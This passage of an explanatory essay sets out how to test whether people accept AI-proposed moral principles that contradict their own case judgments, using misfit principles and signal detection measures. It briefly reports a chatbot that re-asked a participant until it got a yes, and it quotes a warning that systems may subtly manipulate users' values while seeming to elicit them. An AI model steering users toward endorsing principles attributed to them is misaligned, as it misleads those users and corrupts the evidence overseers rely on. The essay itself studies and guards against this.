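# Testing whether people endorse moral principles that do not fit their own case judgments

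## Why is a user's agreement with a proposed principle not enough?

Someone who thinks Anna was wrong to lie to her brother about money has made a case judgment, a verdict on one particular moral case. If they also think that lying is wrong, they hold a principle, a general rule that yields verdicts on many cases. A principle-proposal system is an AI system that takes in a person's case judgments, infers principles that may lie behind them, and shows the person those principles. When the person agrees, developers often treat the agreement as proof that the system has described the person's moral views correctly.

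The misfit test checks whether a user's agreement with a principle is good evidence that it matches their case judgments. Researchers show some people principles that do not match their judgments, present them as if they did, and count how often people accept them. These misfits can come from a random pool, from another person's answers, or from reversing a principle that does match. If people accept misfits almost as often as matching principles, their agreement is poor evidence of a match.

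### Judgments, principles and reflective equilibrium

The expectation that principles should fit case judgments comes from moral philosophy. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls used the term "reflective equilibrium" for a way of bringing the two into line. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* defines it as the mutual adjustment of principles and judgments in the light of relevant argument and theory. A person starts from considered judgments, which are those she makes when she is reasonably well informed, is not scared or upset, and has nothing to gain or lose by the answer. She then looks for principles that would account for these judgments. Where the two clash, she changes one or the other until they cohere. Knight (2017), in *Reflective Equilibrium*, gives the example of someone who considers the principle that lying is always wrong but also judges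 that lying to save a life would not be wrong. She can loosen the principle or decide that the life-saving lie would be wrong after all.

In reflective equilibrium, a principle can't be part of a person's equilibrium unless she accepts it, so it makes sense for a system to ask whether she does. But her agreement doesn't establish that the principle describes the outlook she already had. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats judgments as expressions of an outlook and principles as candidate representations of it, and a candidate can be wrong. The method also allows her to adopt a principle simply because it appeals to her, and then change the judgments that conflict with it. Her "yes" may therefore mean that the principle fits what she already thought, or that she has decided to think differently.

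How much thought went into the agreement also matters. Knight distinguishes narrow reflective equilibrium, in which a person mostly makes her existing views more consistent, from wide reflective equilibrium, in which she weighs rival principles and the arguments for and against them. A screen with one principle and an "I agree" button gives the user no rival principles or arguments to weigh. Brophy (2025), in *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment*, finds a related gap in how AI companies train chatbots on a written list of principles, known as a constitution. The training uses the principles to correct the chatbot's answers, but the principles are often not revised in light of the answers.

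### From ten judgments to one principle

*Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual steps for deriving principles from judgments with a language model. The paper uses people's choices between two chatbot answers, with written reasons, but the same steps can be applied to moral cases. First, a language model rewrites each judgment as one or more general statements. Second, software converts each statement into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for similar meanings, and groups the statements whose numbers are close. Third, a language model condenses the central statements of each group into a single principle. Fourth, a language model applies each principle to the original cases, abstaining where the principle is irrelevant, and the researchers count how often the result matches the human choice. They keep the principles that score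 best. If there are only a handful of judgments from one person, a system can skip the grouping.

The scoring step measures a principle's coverage, which is the share of all cases to which it applies, and its fit score, which is the share of those cases on which its verdict matches the person's own. Bell and colleagues score their principles on the same data that produced them, but a strict fit score uses fresh cases, because almost any rule looks good on the examples that inspired it. A principle is fitting if it has a high fit score for the person who sees it, and misfit if that score is low.

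A principle can match a person's choices well and still miss what the person had in mind. Bell and colleagues give the example of a nonsense message, "I have a flurk in my glooben!", and two polite replies that ask for clarification. The human rater preferred the longer reply. The rater's written reasons concerned tone, because the shorter reply had asked for a rephrasing "in English", which seemed dismissive. Someone who saw only the choice might guess that the rater likes detail. Inverse Constitutional AI, an earlier method, infers principles from choices alone, without such reasons. Adding them helps, but Bell and colleagues concede that several sets of principles may still explain the same choices equally well.

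Nora, an invented user, gives ten judgments about lying and promises to a system that proposes moral principles. It offers her one principle: "It is all right to lie or break a promise when that spares someone else pain or harm."

| Case | Nora's judgment | The principle's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A man tells his grandmother he loves the scarf she knitted. He dislikes it. | Not wrong | Not wrong |
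| A woman lies to a violent man about where his former wife lives. | Not wrong | Not wrong |
| A nurse breaks a lunch promise to help an injured cyclist. | Not wrong | Not wrong |
| A son tells his dying father that the family shop is thriving. It has closed. | Not wrong | Not wrong |
| A teacher breaks a promise of secrecy to get help for a pupil whose parents beat him. | Not wrong | Not wrong |
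| A wife hides her husband's diagnosis from him so that he can enjoy his holiday. | Wrong | Not wrong |
| A seller says a car has never been in a crash. It has. | Wrong | None |
| A father skips the school play he promised to attend, to watch football. | Wrong | None |
| A student invents a death in the family to get more time for an essay. | Wrong | None |
| A man forgets his promise to water a neighbour's plants. | Wrong | None |

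The principle applies to six of the ten cases and matches Nora's judgment in five of them. The system labels it "your principle", and Nora clicks "yes". The opposite principle, "A lie or a broken promise is wrong even when it would spare someone else pain or harm", applies to the same six cases but matches her judgment in only one, the hidden diagnosis. It is still a respectable view, and people admire its sternness, so Nora might also have clicked "yes" if the system had labelled it "your principle". Her agreement with the first principle doesn't show whether she would have rejected the opposite one.

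### What people have approved so far

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, relied on this kind of agreement in a method they call moral graph elicitation. They recruited 500 people, representative of the United States by age, sex and political affiliation, and had OpenAI's language model GPT-4 interview them. Each participant picked one of three questions a user might ask a chatbot (on abortion, on a son who refuses to do his homework, or on the weapons of the January 6 rioters) and explained what a good answer should take into account. GPT-4 could ask for personal stories or role models, and it pressed participants on what they pay attention to when they make such choices. It then wrote a "values card", with a title, a short summary and a list of things to attend to, which the participant could revise until satisfied. Participants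 also read short generated stories about someone who moves from one value to another, and said whether that person had become wiser. Their answers link the cards into a network, the moral graph, which is meant as a target for training AI models.

In the trial, 97% of participants arrived at a card, and 89.1% agreed that they felt well represented (a 4 or 5 on a five-point scale). The first report on the trial, the Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT*, treats this as a success and adds that participants thought the cards captured what they cared about better than their own earlier answers did. It also cautions that participants were judging only the process, since none of them had used a model trained on the result.

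The trial did not test whether participants would reject a card that did not fit them. Klingefjord and colleagues ran comparison groups on Pol.is, a platform where people vote on one another's statements, and those groups gave lower ratings. But they went through a different process, so the difference in ratings is not evidence either way. The closest the trial came to such a test was when a new card closely resembled an existing one. The software then showed the participant the existing card, which came from someone else's interview, and 95% felt that it represented them well. But the software made this switch only when the two cards seemed to express the same value, so a high figure is to be expected.

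Another result is open to two readings. Participants saw a mix of cards, some from interviews about their own scenario and some from interviews about the other two, and picked those they thought wise to apply. They picked 38.2% of the first sort and 38.3% of the second. For Klingefjord and colleagues this is evidence that the values carry over to new situations, which was what they hoped for. Cards bland enough to suit any situation would produce the same pair of numbers. (So might the selection procedure, which favoured cards similar to the participant's own.)

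Klingefjord and colleagues include a transcript that gives some idea of how someone comes to approve a principle. A participant who opposed abortion on religious grounds received a card called "Religious Adherence", under which ChatGPT should help users adhere to their religious beliefs. The participant's reply began "Yes exactly" but added that the user had to be a Christian, because encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist would violate the participant's own faith. The chatbot explained that the card was about the participant's personal values and asked again, and the participant said no. The chatbot then asked only about the participant's own conversations with ChatGPT. The participant answered "Yes but only with fellow Christians", and the chatbot thanked them for submitting the value. The transcript shows no change to the card. This is only one conversation, but a simple count of approvals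 would hide the participant's objection.

The team then moved on to training, and Klingefjord's *Wise AI* describes a small project to fine-tune an open model on synthetic data. In December 2025 all three researchers joined a larger group in publishing *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025). They warn that a system can take its own suggestions as proof of a user's values, and that a user may be satisfied either because the system elicited their values well or because it subtly manipulated them, "with no clear way to tell the difference". They direct this warning at systems that store values as plain text, and recommend more structured formats such as the values card, though they describe the structured approach as still mostly theoretical. The structure may well help, but the difficulty remains because a participant still reads a card that a chatbot wrote and says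 yes or no to it.

In a January 2026 study, Bell and colleagues used the steps described above to build a constitution of ten principles for AI behaviour from people's written reasons and general statements of values. For comparison, they built a second constitution of ten principles with Inverse Constitutional AI. Of the 101 people they recruited, 51 compared the two constitutions as wholes, and 41 of those (80%) personally preferred the new one. The other 50 each rated six individual principles, three from each constitution, and showed no clear preference. Their average personal agreement was 4.44 out of 5 for principles from the new constitution and 4.57 for the others, a difference well within the margin of error.

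Bell and colleagues conclude that a constitution is more than the sum of its parts. A simpler explanation may be that nearly everyone agrees with nearly any decent-sounding principle when it appears alone. The least popular of the twenty still averaged 4.07 for personal agreement, and the lists include items such as "Provide helpful, relevant information to the user." Ratings this close to the top of the scale can hardly separate one principle from another. They also could not measure the kind of fit that matters for Nora, because the principles did not come from the raters' own data.

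Both studies seek principles for a population, since the moral graph and the constitution are each meant to guide a model that serves many people. Bell and colleagues insist that their constitutions are only candidates, which the people concerned should discuss and ratify. Broad agreement is a merit in itself for that purpose, but it is a warning sign when a system presents a principle as Nora's own, because a principle that everybody accepts cannot show that the system has captured her views in particular.

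### Five explanations of a yes

When Nora agrees that the principle is hers, at least five things could be going on.

1. The principle fits. It matches her judgments, including ones the system has not seen, and she recognises it.
2. The principle is vague. "Be thoughtful about what you tell people" is compatible with all ten of her judgments and with their opposites. Klingefjord and colleagues complain of such statements in earlier work on public input to AI, where "The AI should always do the right thing" won wide support. Psychologists know a version of this as the Barnum effect, the tendency to rate vague, widely true descriptions as accurate accounts of oneself.
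3. The principle is widely admired. It may be quite definite, as the stern rule against kind lies is, and still attract people who do not judge cases by it.
4. The system seems authoritative. It has read her answers and tells her that the principle comes from them, a step called attribution. She may assume that it has noticed something she missed.
5. She is being agreeable. Saying yes is polite, and it ends the conversation.

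These reasons can combine. Nora may answer honestly and still be wrong, because any of the first four could lead her to believe that a principle is hers. Asking her how sure she is would not help much either, since an admired principle from an authoritative source could make her very sure.

### The test in its simplest form

Nora's single yes is not enough to distinguish between these explanations, but a comparison can begin to. Researchers collect case judgments from a group of people and have the system infer principles as usual. A randomly chosen half of the group sees a principle that fits their judgments, and the other half sees one that doesn't. Everything else stays the same, including the layout, the claim that the principle comes from the person's own answers, and the question at the end. The researchers then compare the two halves' endorsement rates, the share of principles that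 people accept as their own.

If 90% of people accept the fitting principles and 30% accept the misfits, agreement is evidence of fit, although the 30% shows that it is not proof. If the rates are 90% and 85%, most people would have agreed whatever the system had inferred, so the 90% is almost no evidence that the system understood anyone. That result would suggest the other four explanations, but it would not show which of them is right. It could also mean that some people found the misfit persuasive and changed their minds, as reflective equilibrium allows.

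Low acceptance rates for both fitting and misfit principles would suggest that people are hard to please, or that they don't recognise even the fitting principles, despite their good scores. If people accepted the misfits more often, the researchers should first check whether the misfits were nicer to read. A principle that matches someone's judgments can be unflattering, and Nora might prefer to be a person who never lies.

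## How is a misfit principle made, and how is the misfit checked?

A misfit test works only if the misfit principles really do fit the person's judgments poorly. If researchers show Nora a supposed misfit that matches most of her judgments, she is right to accept it, but they will count her acceptance as an error. So they have to score the misfits against her judgments, just as they score the principle the system actually proposes.

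### Coverage and fit score

As formulas, the two measures of a principle are:

*coverage* = cases to which the principle applies ÷ all cases

*fit score* = cases on which its verdict matches the person's ÷ cases to which it applies

*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) defines the same two quantities for choices between chatbot answers, but calls the fit score "accuracy".

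On Nora's original ten cases, her principle has a coverage of 0.6 and a fit score of 5/6, or about 0.83. Suppose she judges ten new cases, and the principle applies to eight of them and matches her judgment in seven. Its coverage on the new cases is 0.8 and its fit score is 7/8, or 0.875. An exact reversal of the principle applies to the same eight cases but gives the opposite verdict in each, so it matches her judgment only in the one case the original missed, for a fit score of 1/8, or 0.125. When there are two possible verdicts and coverage is unchanged, the reversal's fit score is always one minus the original's.

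A rule can match seven of Nora's eight verdicts by luck. If its verdicts are unrelated to hers and each has a 50% chance of matching, it has about a 3.5% chance of matching at least seven. A system that tries a hundred such rules will find, on average, three or four that do that well.

Luck of this kind does not carry over to new cases. Clifford and colleagues, for example, had the language model DeepSeek v3.1 infer principles from AlpacaEval, a collection of human choices between chatbot answers. The thirty principles they selected matched, on average, 88% of the choices they applied to in the original data, but only 59% in new data, where guessing would match 50%. The median principle applied to only about two of the 520 original comparisons (0.4%).

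### How Inverse Constitutional AI finds its principles

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024), the method that Bell and colleagues used for comparison, builds these scores into the search for principles. It starts from pairs of answers and a record of which answer a person preferred. A language model looks at one pair at a time and proposes short rules that might explain the choice, all beginning "Select the response that". It does this with two different prompts, because a single prompt gave too narrow a range of rules, and one of the two pushes it towards rules that favour bad answers. Software then groups the rules by meaning and keeps one at random from each group.

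As in Bell and colleagues' procedure, a language model then judges which answer in each pair each remaining rule favors, or that the rule doesn't apply. The method drops rules that apply to fewer than 10% of the pairs, ranks the rest by the number of judgments that match the person's preference minus the number that don't, and keeps the top few as the constitution. As a final check, a language model reads the whole constitution and picks an answer in each pair, and the researchers count how often it picks the one the person preferred.

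The ranking favors breadth as well as fit. Nora's principle, with five cases right and one wrong, would score four. A narrower principle that applied to three cases and got them all right would score three and rank below Nora's.

### Random principles

The table shows some of the principles that researchers could present to Nora, scored on her original ten cases.

| Kind | Principle | Coverage | Fit score |
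|---|---|---|---|
| Original | It is all right to lie or break a promise when that spares someone else pain or harm. | 0.6 | 0.83 |
| Random | People who can afford it should give to charity. | 0 | None |
| Swapped | A lie is wrong, whatever the reason for it. | 0.6 | 0.50 |
| Reversed | A lie or a broken promise is wrong even when it would spare someone else pain or harm. | 0.6 | 0.17 |
| Near miss | It is all right to lie, but not to break a promise, when that spares someone else pain or harm. | 0.6 | 0.50 |
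| Near miss | It is all right to lie or break a promise when that protects someone else from physical harm. | 0.3 | 1.00 |
| Generic | Be thoughtful about what you tell people. | 0 | None |

Researchers draw a random principle from a pool without looking at the person's judgments. This measures how often people accept a principle as their own when it isn't based on anything they said. But a random principle may not apply to any of the person's cases. The one about charity applies to none of Nora's, so it has no fit score. She might reject it because she remembers no question about charity, or accept it because she believes in giving. Neither answer shows whether she can tell that a principle conflicts with her judgments.

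A better pool would contain only principles about lies and promises. The system's own discarded candidates are a convenient source, since they share the topic and style of the principles it keeps. They also tend to fit the judgments poorly. Using a version of AlpacaEval in which they had flipped every human choice, Findeis and colleagues found that picking candidates at random instead of by score reduced the share of choices the constitution reproduced from 66% to 41%. Occasionally a candidate will still fit by luck, so researchers need to score each one they draw and set aside any that fit.

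### Swapped principles

A swapped principle is one that the system inferred from someone else's judgments. It is as polished as the participant's own principle because the system inferred both from a real person's judgments. It tests whether people can tell their own principle from a stranger's.

Findeis and colleagues made a swap of this kind, though they tested it on a language model rather than on the users whose principles they swapped. They chose two users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbot answers, because their preferences differed. One user had nine recorded choices and the other had twelve. The researchers derived a constitution of three principles from each user's choices. The model matched 93% of user A's choices when given A's constitution and 83% when given B's. It matched 94% of user B's choices with B's constitution and 80% with A's.

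Findeis and colleagues conclude that personal constitutions do not transfer well. But there were so few choices that the gaps amount to roughly one choice per user, and there were no new choices to score. Without a constitution, the model matched 83% of A's choices and 89% of B's. B's constitution would make a poor misfit for A, since a score of 83% is as good as the score of Nora's own principle in the table.

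The content of the principles may explain this. The prompt for this experiment forbade generic rules, yet one of A's constitutions opens with a preference for clear and accurate explanations, which nearly everyone shares. Another contains a rule about getting the Beatles' timeline right, which covers no cases for anyone who never asked about the band.

Swapping worked better between groups that disagreed. Findeis and colleagues compared two groups born in different regions, using PRISM, a collection of conversations rated by people from many countries. One group's constitutions mostly asked for concise answers, and the other's often asked for more detail. Before the swap, the constitutions matched 77% of the first group's choices and 61% of the second's, and after it they matched 50% and 38%.

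Differences in topic can also make a swap look more informative than it is. *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic* (Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues, 2026) studied a language model that sorts news articles into categories using six earlier articles from the user's history. With the right user's history, the model was correct 79.4% of the time. Substituting a random other user's history lowered accuracy by 10.1 percentage points, but this overstates how much the model had learned about the individual, because most of the drop came from the change of topic. A similar user's history lowered accuracy by only 3.6 points, and an artificial history, assembled from other people's articles to match the user's in category and content, lowered it by 0.9. Even when the model saw only the category labels of the six articles, a random swap produced 86% of the full drop.

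The same would happen if Nora had judged lies and the other person had judged experiments on animals. She could reject a principle about animals without knowing anything about her own moral views. The simplest remedy is to give everyone the same cases. Where that is impossible, researchers can borrow a precaution from *Less Is Personal*, in which Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) replace items in one user's history with items from other users. They match the items on topic, relevance and length, without looking at what either user did. In a misfit test, researchers would choose replacement principles by topic and length, and only then check which of them conflict with the recipient's judgments.

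That check matters because people resemble one another. *Is what is beautiful good and still more accurately understood?* explains that someone can describe a stranger's personality fairly accurately just by knowing what people are usually like. In *The impostor phenomenon in the eye of knowledgeable others*, mothers' ratings of their children's personalities correlated at 0.47 with the children's own ratings, and friends' ratings at 0.41. When the researchers counted only what set each person apart from the average, the correlations fell to 0.29 and 0.23.

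Psychologists isolate this distinctive part by subtracting the average person's answers, as *Who Did I Swipe On?* does for people who meet through online dating. A similar subtraction is possible for principles. If Nora's principle has a fit score of 0.875 for her and an average of 0.85 for everyone else who judged the same cases, it describes her well, but it describes the others almost as well. It would therefore probably also fit another participant who was shown it.

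### Reversed principles and near misses

A reversed principle implies the opposite verdict on every case the original covers, so it is the starkest possible misfit. The reversal of Nora's principle is "It is wrong to lie to spare someone pain." Merely denying her principle, as in "It is not always all right to lie to spare someone pain," is not enough, because the denial settles hardly any particular case.

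Replacing a principle with its opposite can change how many cases it applies to. Findeis and colleagues scored the rule "uses more formal language" on AlpacaEval, where it matched 56.8% of the choices it applied to. The rule "feels more casual and friendly" matched 43.8%, so the two look like near-perfect opposites. But by the language model's labels, the formal rule was relevant to only 6.8% of the comparisons and the casual one to 67.3%. Someone shown both would be judging one claim about a few cases and another about most of them. Preferences for overly long answers and for concise ones made a better pair. On Chatbot Arena data they matched 57.1% and 42.9% of choices, and each applied to more than 95% of the comparisons.

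A reversal can also be so unattractive that nobody would accept it. When Findeis and colleagues flipped the choices in AlpacaEval and ran their method on the result, some of the rules it produced favoured misleading answers, or answers with "incorrect or nonsensical logic". If people deny that such a rule is theirs, that doesn't show they know their own principles, because they would have rejected it whatever they had chosen. Nora's reversal is respectable enough to avoid this problem, but the reversal of "It is wrong to hurt people for fun" is not. Researchers can check for this beforehand by asking other people whether they agree with each reversal, without making any claim about where it came from, and keeping only those that a fair number accept.

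A near miss changes a single clause to test how closely people read. "It is all right to lie, but not to break a promise, when that spares someone else pain or harm" still applies to six of Nora's cases. But it now gives the wrong verdict on the nurse who stops for the cyclist and the teacher who gets help for the pupil, as well as on the hidden diagnosis, so its fit score drops from 0.83 to 0.50. If people accept this version as readily as the original, they may be responding to the general idea that kindness can excuse dishonesty and not to the clause about promises. This is a milder failing than accepting the opposite of one's view. Some may also have noticed the clause but accepted the principle because the rest was close enough.

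An edit meant to worsen a principle's fit can improve it instead. If the researchers replace "spares someone else pain or harm" with "protects someone else from physical harm", the principle no longer applies to the scarf, the dying father or the hidden diagnosis. It still applies to three cases and matches all three, so its coverage halves but its fit score rises to 1.00. Nora would have good reason to prefer the new version.

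### Why generic principles belong in the test

"Be thoughtful about what you tell people" gives no verdict on any of Nora's cases, so it is neither fitting nor misfit. The test should include generic principles like this one to show how much agreement a system can get with no information about the person. Suppose that people accept 90% of the fitting principles, 40% of the misfits and 90% of the generic ones. They can evidently spot a principle that conflicts with their judgments. But a system that offered only platitudes would also get 90% approval, so a high approval rate would not show that a system had learned anything about its users. If the test left out the generic principles, the gap between 90% and 40% could be mistaken for a complete success.

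*UXBench Pro* (2026) found a related effect among evaluators of personalised chatbot answers. Evaluators who knew nothing about the user preferred the unpersonalised answer in 62.5% of comparisons, and those who saw the user's true profile preferred it in 54.8%. Replacing the true profile with a scrambled one removed 57% of that shift, so the match between user and profile mattered, but the rest remained even when the profile was wrong.

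### Making every principle serve twice

Even a well-chosen misfit may be more or less appealing than the fitting principle. The swapped design deals with this by using each principle as the fitting one for some people and the misfit for others. Omar, another invented user, thinks the kind lies and broken promises in Nora's list were wrong. The system infers the stern rule for him and the lenient one for Nora. Researchers show each principle to some people like Nora and some like Omar, always claiming that it comes from their own answers.

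Suppose the lenient principle is more popular than the stern one, so that 70% of people accept the lenient principle when it doesn't fit their judgments, but 40% accept the stern one when it doesn't fit. Suppose also that a good fit adds ten percentage points to either figure.

| | People like Nora | People like Omar |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient principle | 80% (fits) | 70% (misfit) |
| Stern principle | 40% (misfit) | 50% (fits) |

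Researchers who tested only people like Nora would find 80% acceptance for the fitting principle and 40% for the misfit, and would conclude that fit raises acceptance by 40 points. With both groups, acceptance averages 65% when the principle fits and 55% when it doesn't, so the correct difference is 10 points. The lenient principle's popularity raises both averages equally, so it doesn't affect the difference between them. The same is true of anything else about its wording that appeals equally to both groups.

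Nobody in the misfit condition may receive their own principle, and each principle should appear equally often as a fitting principle and as a misfit. Romanova and colleagues meet the first requirement with a derangement, a reshuffling that leaves nobody with their own item. In one version, they choose the derangement that makes the paired users as similar as possible overall. For a misfit test, researchers would add a limit on the fit score, so that a principle goes only to someone whose judgments it mostly contradicts.

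That limit means the researchers have to drop any principle that fits nearly everyone, because almost nobody can serve as its misfit reader. The results then cover only principles on which people disagree, and these may be easier to recognise than the ones a system usually proposes. The cancelling also works less well near the top of the scale. If 98% of people accept a principle that contradicts their judgments, a good fit can raise acceptance by at most two percentage points.

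Personality researchers have used a simpler version. In *Science versus the stars* (2008), 52 students each tried to pick their own personality profile from a pair, one real and one bogus, and did the same with a pair of astrological charts. The bogus ones were other volunteers' results, drawn at random, according to Discover Magazine's *Are personality tests any more accurate than astrology?*. About 80% of the students picked their own personality profile, compared with 50% expected by chance, but they did no better than chance with the charts. A random draw doesn't guarantee that every profile appears equally often as a bogus one, or that the bogus profile is very different from the student's own.

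### Matching length, tone and appeal

Reversed principles and near misses can't always serve in both roles, because they may not fit anyone's judgments. Researchers then have to match the fitting and misfit versions in other respects. Length is easier to match than tone. Nora's principle and its reversal happen to have eighteen words each, but one sounds forgiving and the other severe, and people may well choose between them on that basis.

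This is the problem of social desirability, the pull towards answers that make a person look good. Bäckström and Björklund (2020), in *The Properties and Utility of Less Evaluative Personality Scales*, measured it for statements in a standard personality questionnaire. The more desirable one group of people found a statement, the more strongly another group tended to say it described them, with a correlation of 0.67. To counter this, the researchers reworded statements so that neither answer sounds better. "Like order" becomes "Am only pleased if things are put in systematic order", and "Avoid contact with others" becomes "Feel at ease even with being alone". Average desirability fell from 6.55 for the standard statements to 5.67 for the reworded ones, on a nine-point scale where five is neutral.

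The rewording takes no special skill. In an earlier study, *Social desirability in personality inventories*, Bäckström and Björklund (2013) had 88 psychology undergraduates do it, and their versions were less loaded but still measured much the same traits. For Nora, researchers might try "Sparing someone else pain or harm is reason enough to lie or break a promise" and, as the reversal, the same sentence with "is not reason enough". The two versions then differ by one word, and neither calls anyone's conduct wrong.

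But rewording a principle can change its meaning. For example, "likes order" does not mean "is pleased only by order". Researchers should therefore recompute coverage and fit for the final wording. They should also reword the fitting principles, since otherwise a difference in style could reveal which principles are misfits.

Another approach is to leave the wording unchanged and pair principles that outside raters find equally admirable. *Development of a Forced-Choice Personality Inventory via Thurstonian Item Response Theory (TIRT)* describes questionnaires in which respondents must choose among equally desirable statements in each block. A misfit test could likewise have Nora choose which of two equally admirable principles is hers.

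### The fit depends on who applies the principle

All these scores depend on knowing what a principle implies in a given case, which is not always obvious. In one of Nora's cases, a wife hides her husband's diagnosis from him. The system counted this as a lie. A stricter reader might say that the wife told no lie and broke no promise, so the principle doesn't apply. On that reading, Nora's principle covers five cases and matches all five, so its fit score rises from 0.83 to 1.00 and the score of its reversal falls from 0.17 to zero.

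Clifford and colleagues measured how much such differences matter, using six language models and three collections of choices between chatbot answers. When two models applied the same principle and both found it relevant, they agreed on which answer it favoured about 72% of the time. Some of that disagreement is noise, since a model that repeated the task gave the same verdict only 80.5% of the time. The rest seems to come from different readings of the text. The weakest model, GPT-5.4-nano, agreed with the others on about 66% of verdicts, while DeepSeek v3.1 and GPT-4o agreed on 80%. Stronger models may therefore disagree less. If Nora's eight new cases were as open to interpretation as these choices, two models that agreed 72% of the time would differ on about two of them, so one could report a fit score of 7/8 and the other 5/8.

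Combining several principles adds further uncertainty. Clifford and colleagues gave a language model the full list of principles and let it decide each case. They also counted each principle as a separate vote and took the majority. The two procedures used the same principles but chose the same answer only 73% of the time, where random choices would agree 50% of the time. After the researchers filtered out weak principles and rewrote ambiguous ones, agreement rose to 78%. A list of principles doesn't include a rule for which of them should give way when they conflict, so whoever applies it has to decide. A system that shows Nora five principles and labels them jointly a good fit relies on such a decision, which she never sees.

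Different principles can also fit the same choices, as Bell and colleagues concede, and Clifford and colleagues found a clear example. DeepSeek v3.1 and GPT-4o mini each produced a list of principles from the PRISM data. DeepSeek's list stressed personal relationships and sympathy with the user's concerns, while GPT-4o mini's stressed practical advice and inviting the user to say more. The lists reproduced 65.7% and 66.0% of the choices in new data, respectively. So a low fit score is clearer evidence against a principle than a high score is for it. A person may also have good reason to reject a principle that fits her judgments, because another that fits them equally well is closer to how she thinks.

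Moral cases may turn out to be clearer or less clear than the chatbot answers in these studies. Either way, whether a principle is a misfit depends on how a reader applies it, and the reader who matters most is the person being asked to accept it. So the test should ask Nora to apply the principle herself. She first judges a set of new cases before seeing any principle, so that the principle can't influence her verdicts. She then sees the principle and says whether it is hers. Finally, she goes through the new cases again and says whether the principle implies that each act was wrong, implies that it was not wrong, or implies nothing either way.

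The researchers can now compute a fit score from her own reading of the principle. If the principle scores low on both the model's reading and hers, and she accepted it anyway, she has endorsed one that, as she understands it, conflicts with her judgments. If it scores low on the model's reading but high on hers, the two readings differ, and she was not mistaken to accept it.

Once she has accepted the principle, she may read it too generously, bending it to fit her own judgments. As a check, people who haven't seen her judgments can apply the principle to the same cases. This also exposes generic principles that look specific. "You may break a promise for something more important" seems to give verdicts, but each reader has to supply their own idea of what is important, so Nora and Omar can each make it match all their own judgments about promises.

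## What can a comparison of endorsement rates show?

Once researchers have fitting and misfit principles whose scores they trust, they can show both kinds to people and count how many accept each. Neither count means much without the other. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, gives an example from memory research. A participant studies 25 faces, later sees the same 25, and says "yes" each time when asked whether the face was in the studied set. The participant may have an excellent memory, or may remember nothing and say yes to everything. The researcher can find out which only by mixing in new faces. Wixted adds that testing only one kind of item is still a surprisingly common mistake.

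The rate at which people endorse principles that don't fit their case judgments isn't very useful on its own. A rate of 60% is a much worse result if people also endorse 60% of the principles that do fit than if they endorse 95% of them.

### Why subtracting one rate from the other is not enough

The difference between the fitting rate and the misfit rate depends on how readily people say yes, as well as on how well they tell the two kinds apart. Wixted compares two participants in the face test. Participant A says "old" to 84% of the old faces and 16% of the new ones, a gap of 68 points. Participant B says "old" to 98% of the old faces and 50% of the new ones, a gap of 48 points. The two may remember the faces equally well, even though B's smaller gap suggests a worse memory.

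Signal detection theory assumes that each face produces a feeling of familiarity, which is stronger on average for old faces but varies enough that some new faces feel more familiar than some old ones. The participant says "old" whenever the feeling exceeds a threshold, called the criterion, which a cautious person sets higher than an easygoing one. In a misfit test, the feeling would be something like "yes, that's what I think", and Nora would accept a principle when that feeling exceeded her criterion.

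The theory has one measure for each part of this account. Discrimination, written d′, is the distance between the average feeling for the two kinds of item, in standard deviations. Response bias, written c, is the distance of the criterion from the midpoint between those averages. For a misfit test the formulas are:

*d′* = z(fitting rate) − z(misfit rate)

*c* = −[z(fitting rate) + z(misfit rate)] ÷ 2

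The function z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, 98% about 2 and 16% about −1. Participant A therefore has a d′ of 1 − (−1) = 2, and B has a d′ of 2 − 0 = 2. They differ only in c, which is 0 for A and −1 for B. A negative c means a lean towards yes. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) points out that some authors leave out the minus sign, so it helps to check which version a study uses. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) uses the same two measures to describe when language models act and when they hold back.

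These formulas assume that the feelings follow a normal curve with the same spread for both kinds of item. Stanislaw and Todorov warn that yes-or-no answers cannot test this assumption, and that d′ will vary with response bias if it is false. It may well be false for principles, since a set of misfits can include both exact opposites and principles that almost fit. Researchers should therefore report the plain percentages alongside d′ and c.

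### Testing fit and attribution together

To measure the effect of attribution, researchers have to vary it separately from fit. They randomly assign people to four groups. Two groups see a principle that fits their case judgments, and two see one that does not. In each pair, one group reads "This principle comes from your own answers" and the other reads no claim about its source. Everyone then answers the same question, such as "Is this a principle you hold?" If the question changed along with the claim, the researchers could not tell which had affected the answers.

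The results in this table are invented.

| | Accept fitting | Accept misfit | Gap | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With attribution | 82% | 60% | 22 points | 0.66 | −0.58 |
| Without attribution | 74% | 38% | 36 points | 0.95 | −0.17 |

In the first row, z(82%) is 0.915 and z(60%) is 0.253. Their difference, d′, is 0.66, and the negative of their average, c, is −0.58.

Telling people that a principle is theirs raises acceptance by 22 points for misfits and 8 points for fitting principles. The 22 points are suggestibility in the strict sense, the extra acceptance of a misfit that the claim causes. But 38% of people accept a misfit even when nobody has told them it is theirs, because it appeals to them and perhaps also because they tend to agree. Researchers who ran only the condition in the first row might attribute the whole 60% to the system's authority, when nearly two thirds of those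 acceptances would have happened anyway.

Attribution could raise endorsement of misfits more than endorsement of fitting principles just by making people readier to say yes. If it had moved c from −0.17 to −0.58 and left d′ at 0.95, people would have accepted 86% of fitting principles and 54% of misfits. Those are increases of 12 and 16 points, which differ because the fitting rate had less room to rise. In the invented results, the increases are 8 and 22 points and d′ falls from 0.95 to 0.66, so people also became worse at telling fitting principles from misfits. One explanation would be that people who hear that a principle comes from their own answers stop checking whether they believe it.

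### Where a lean towards yes comes from

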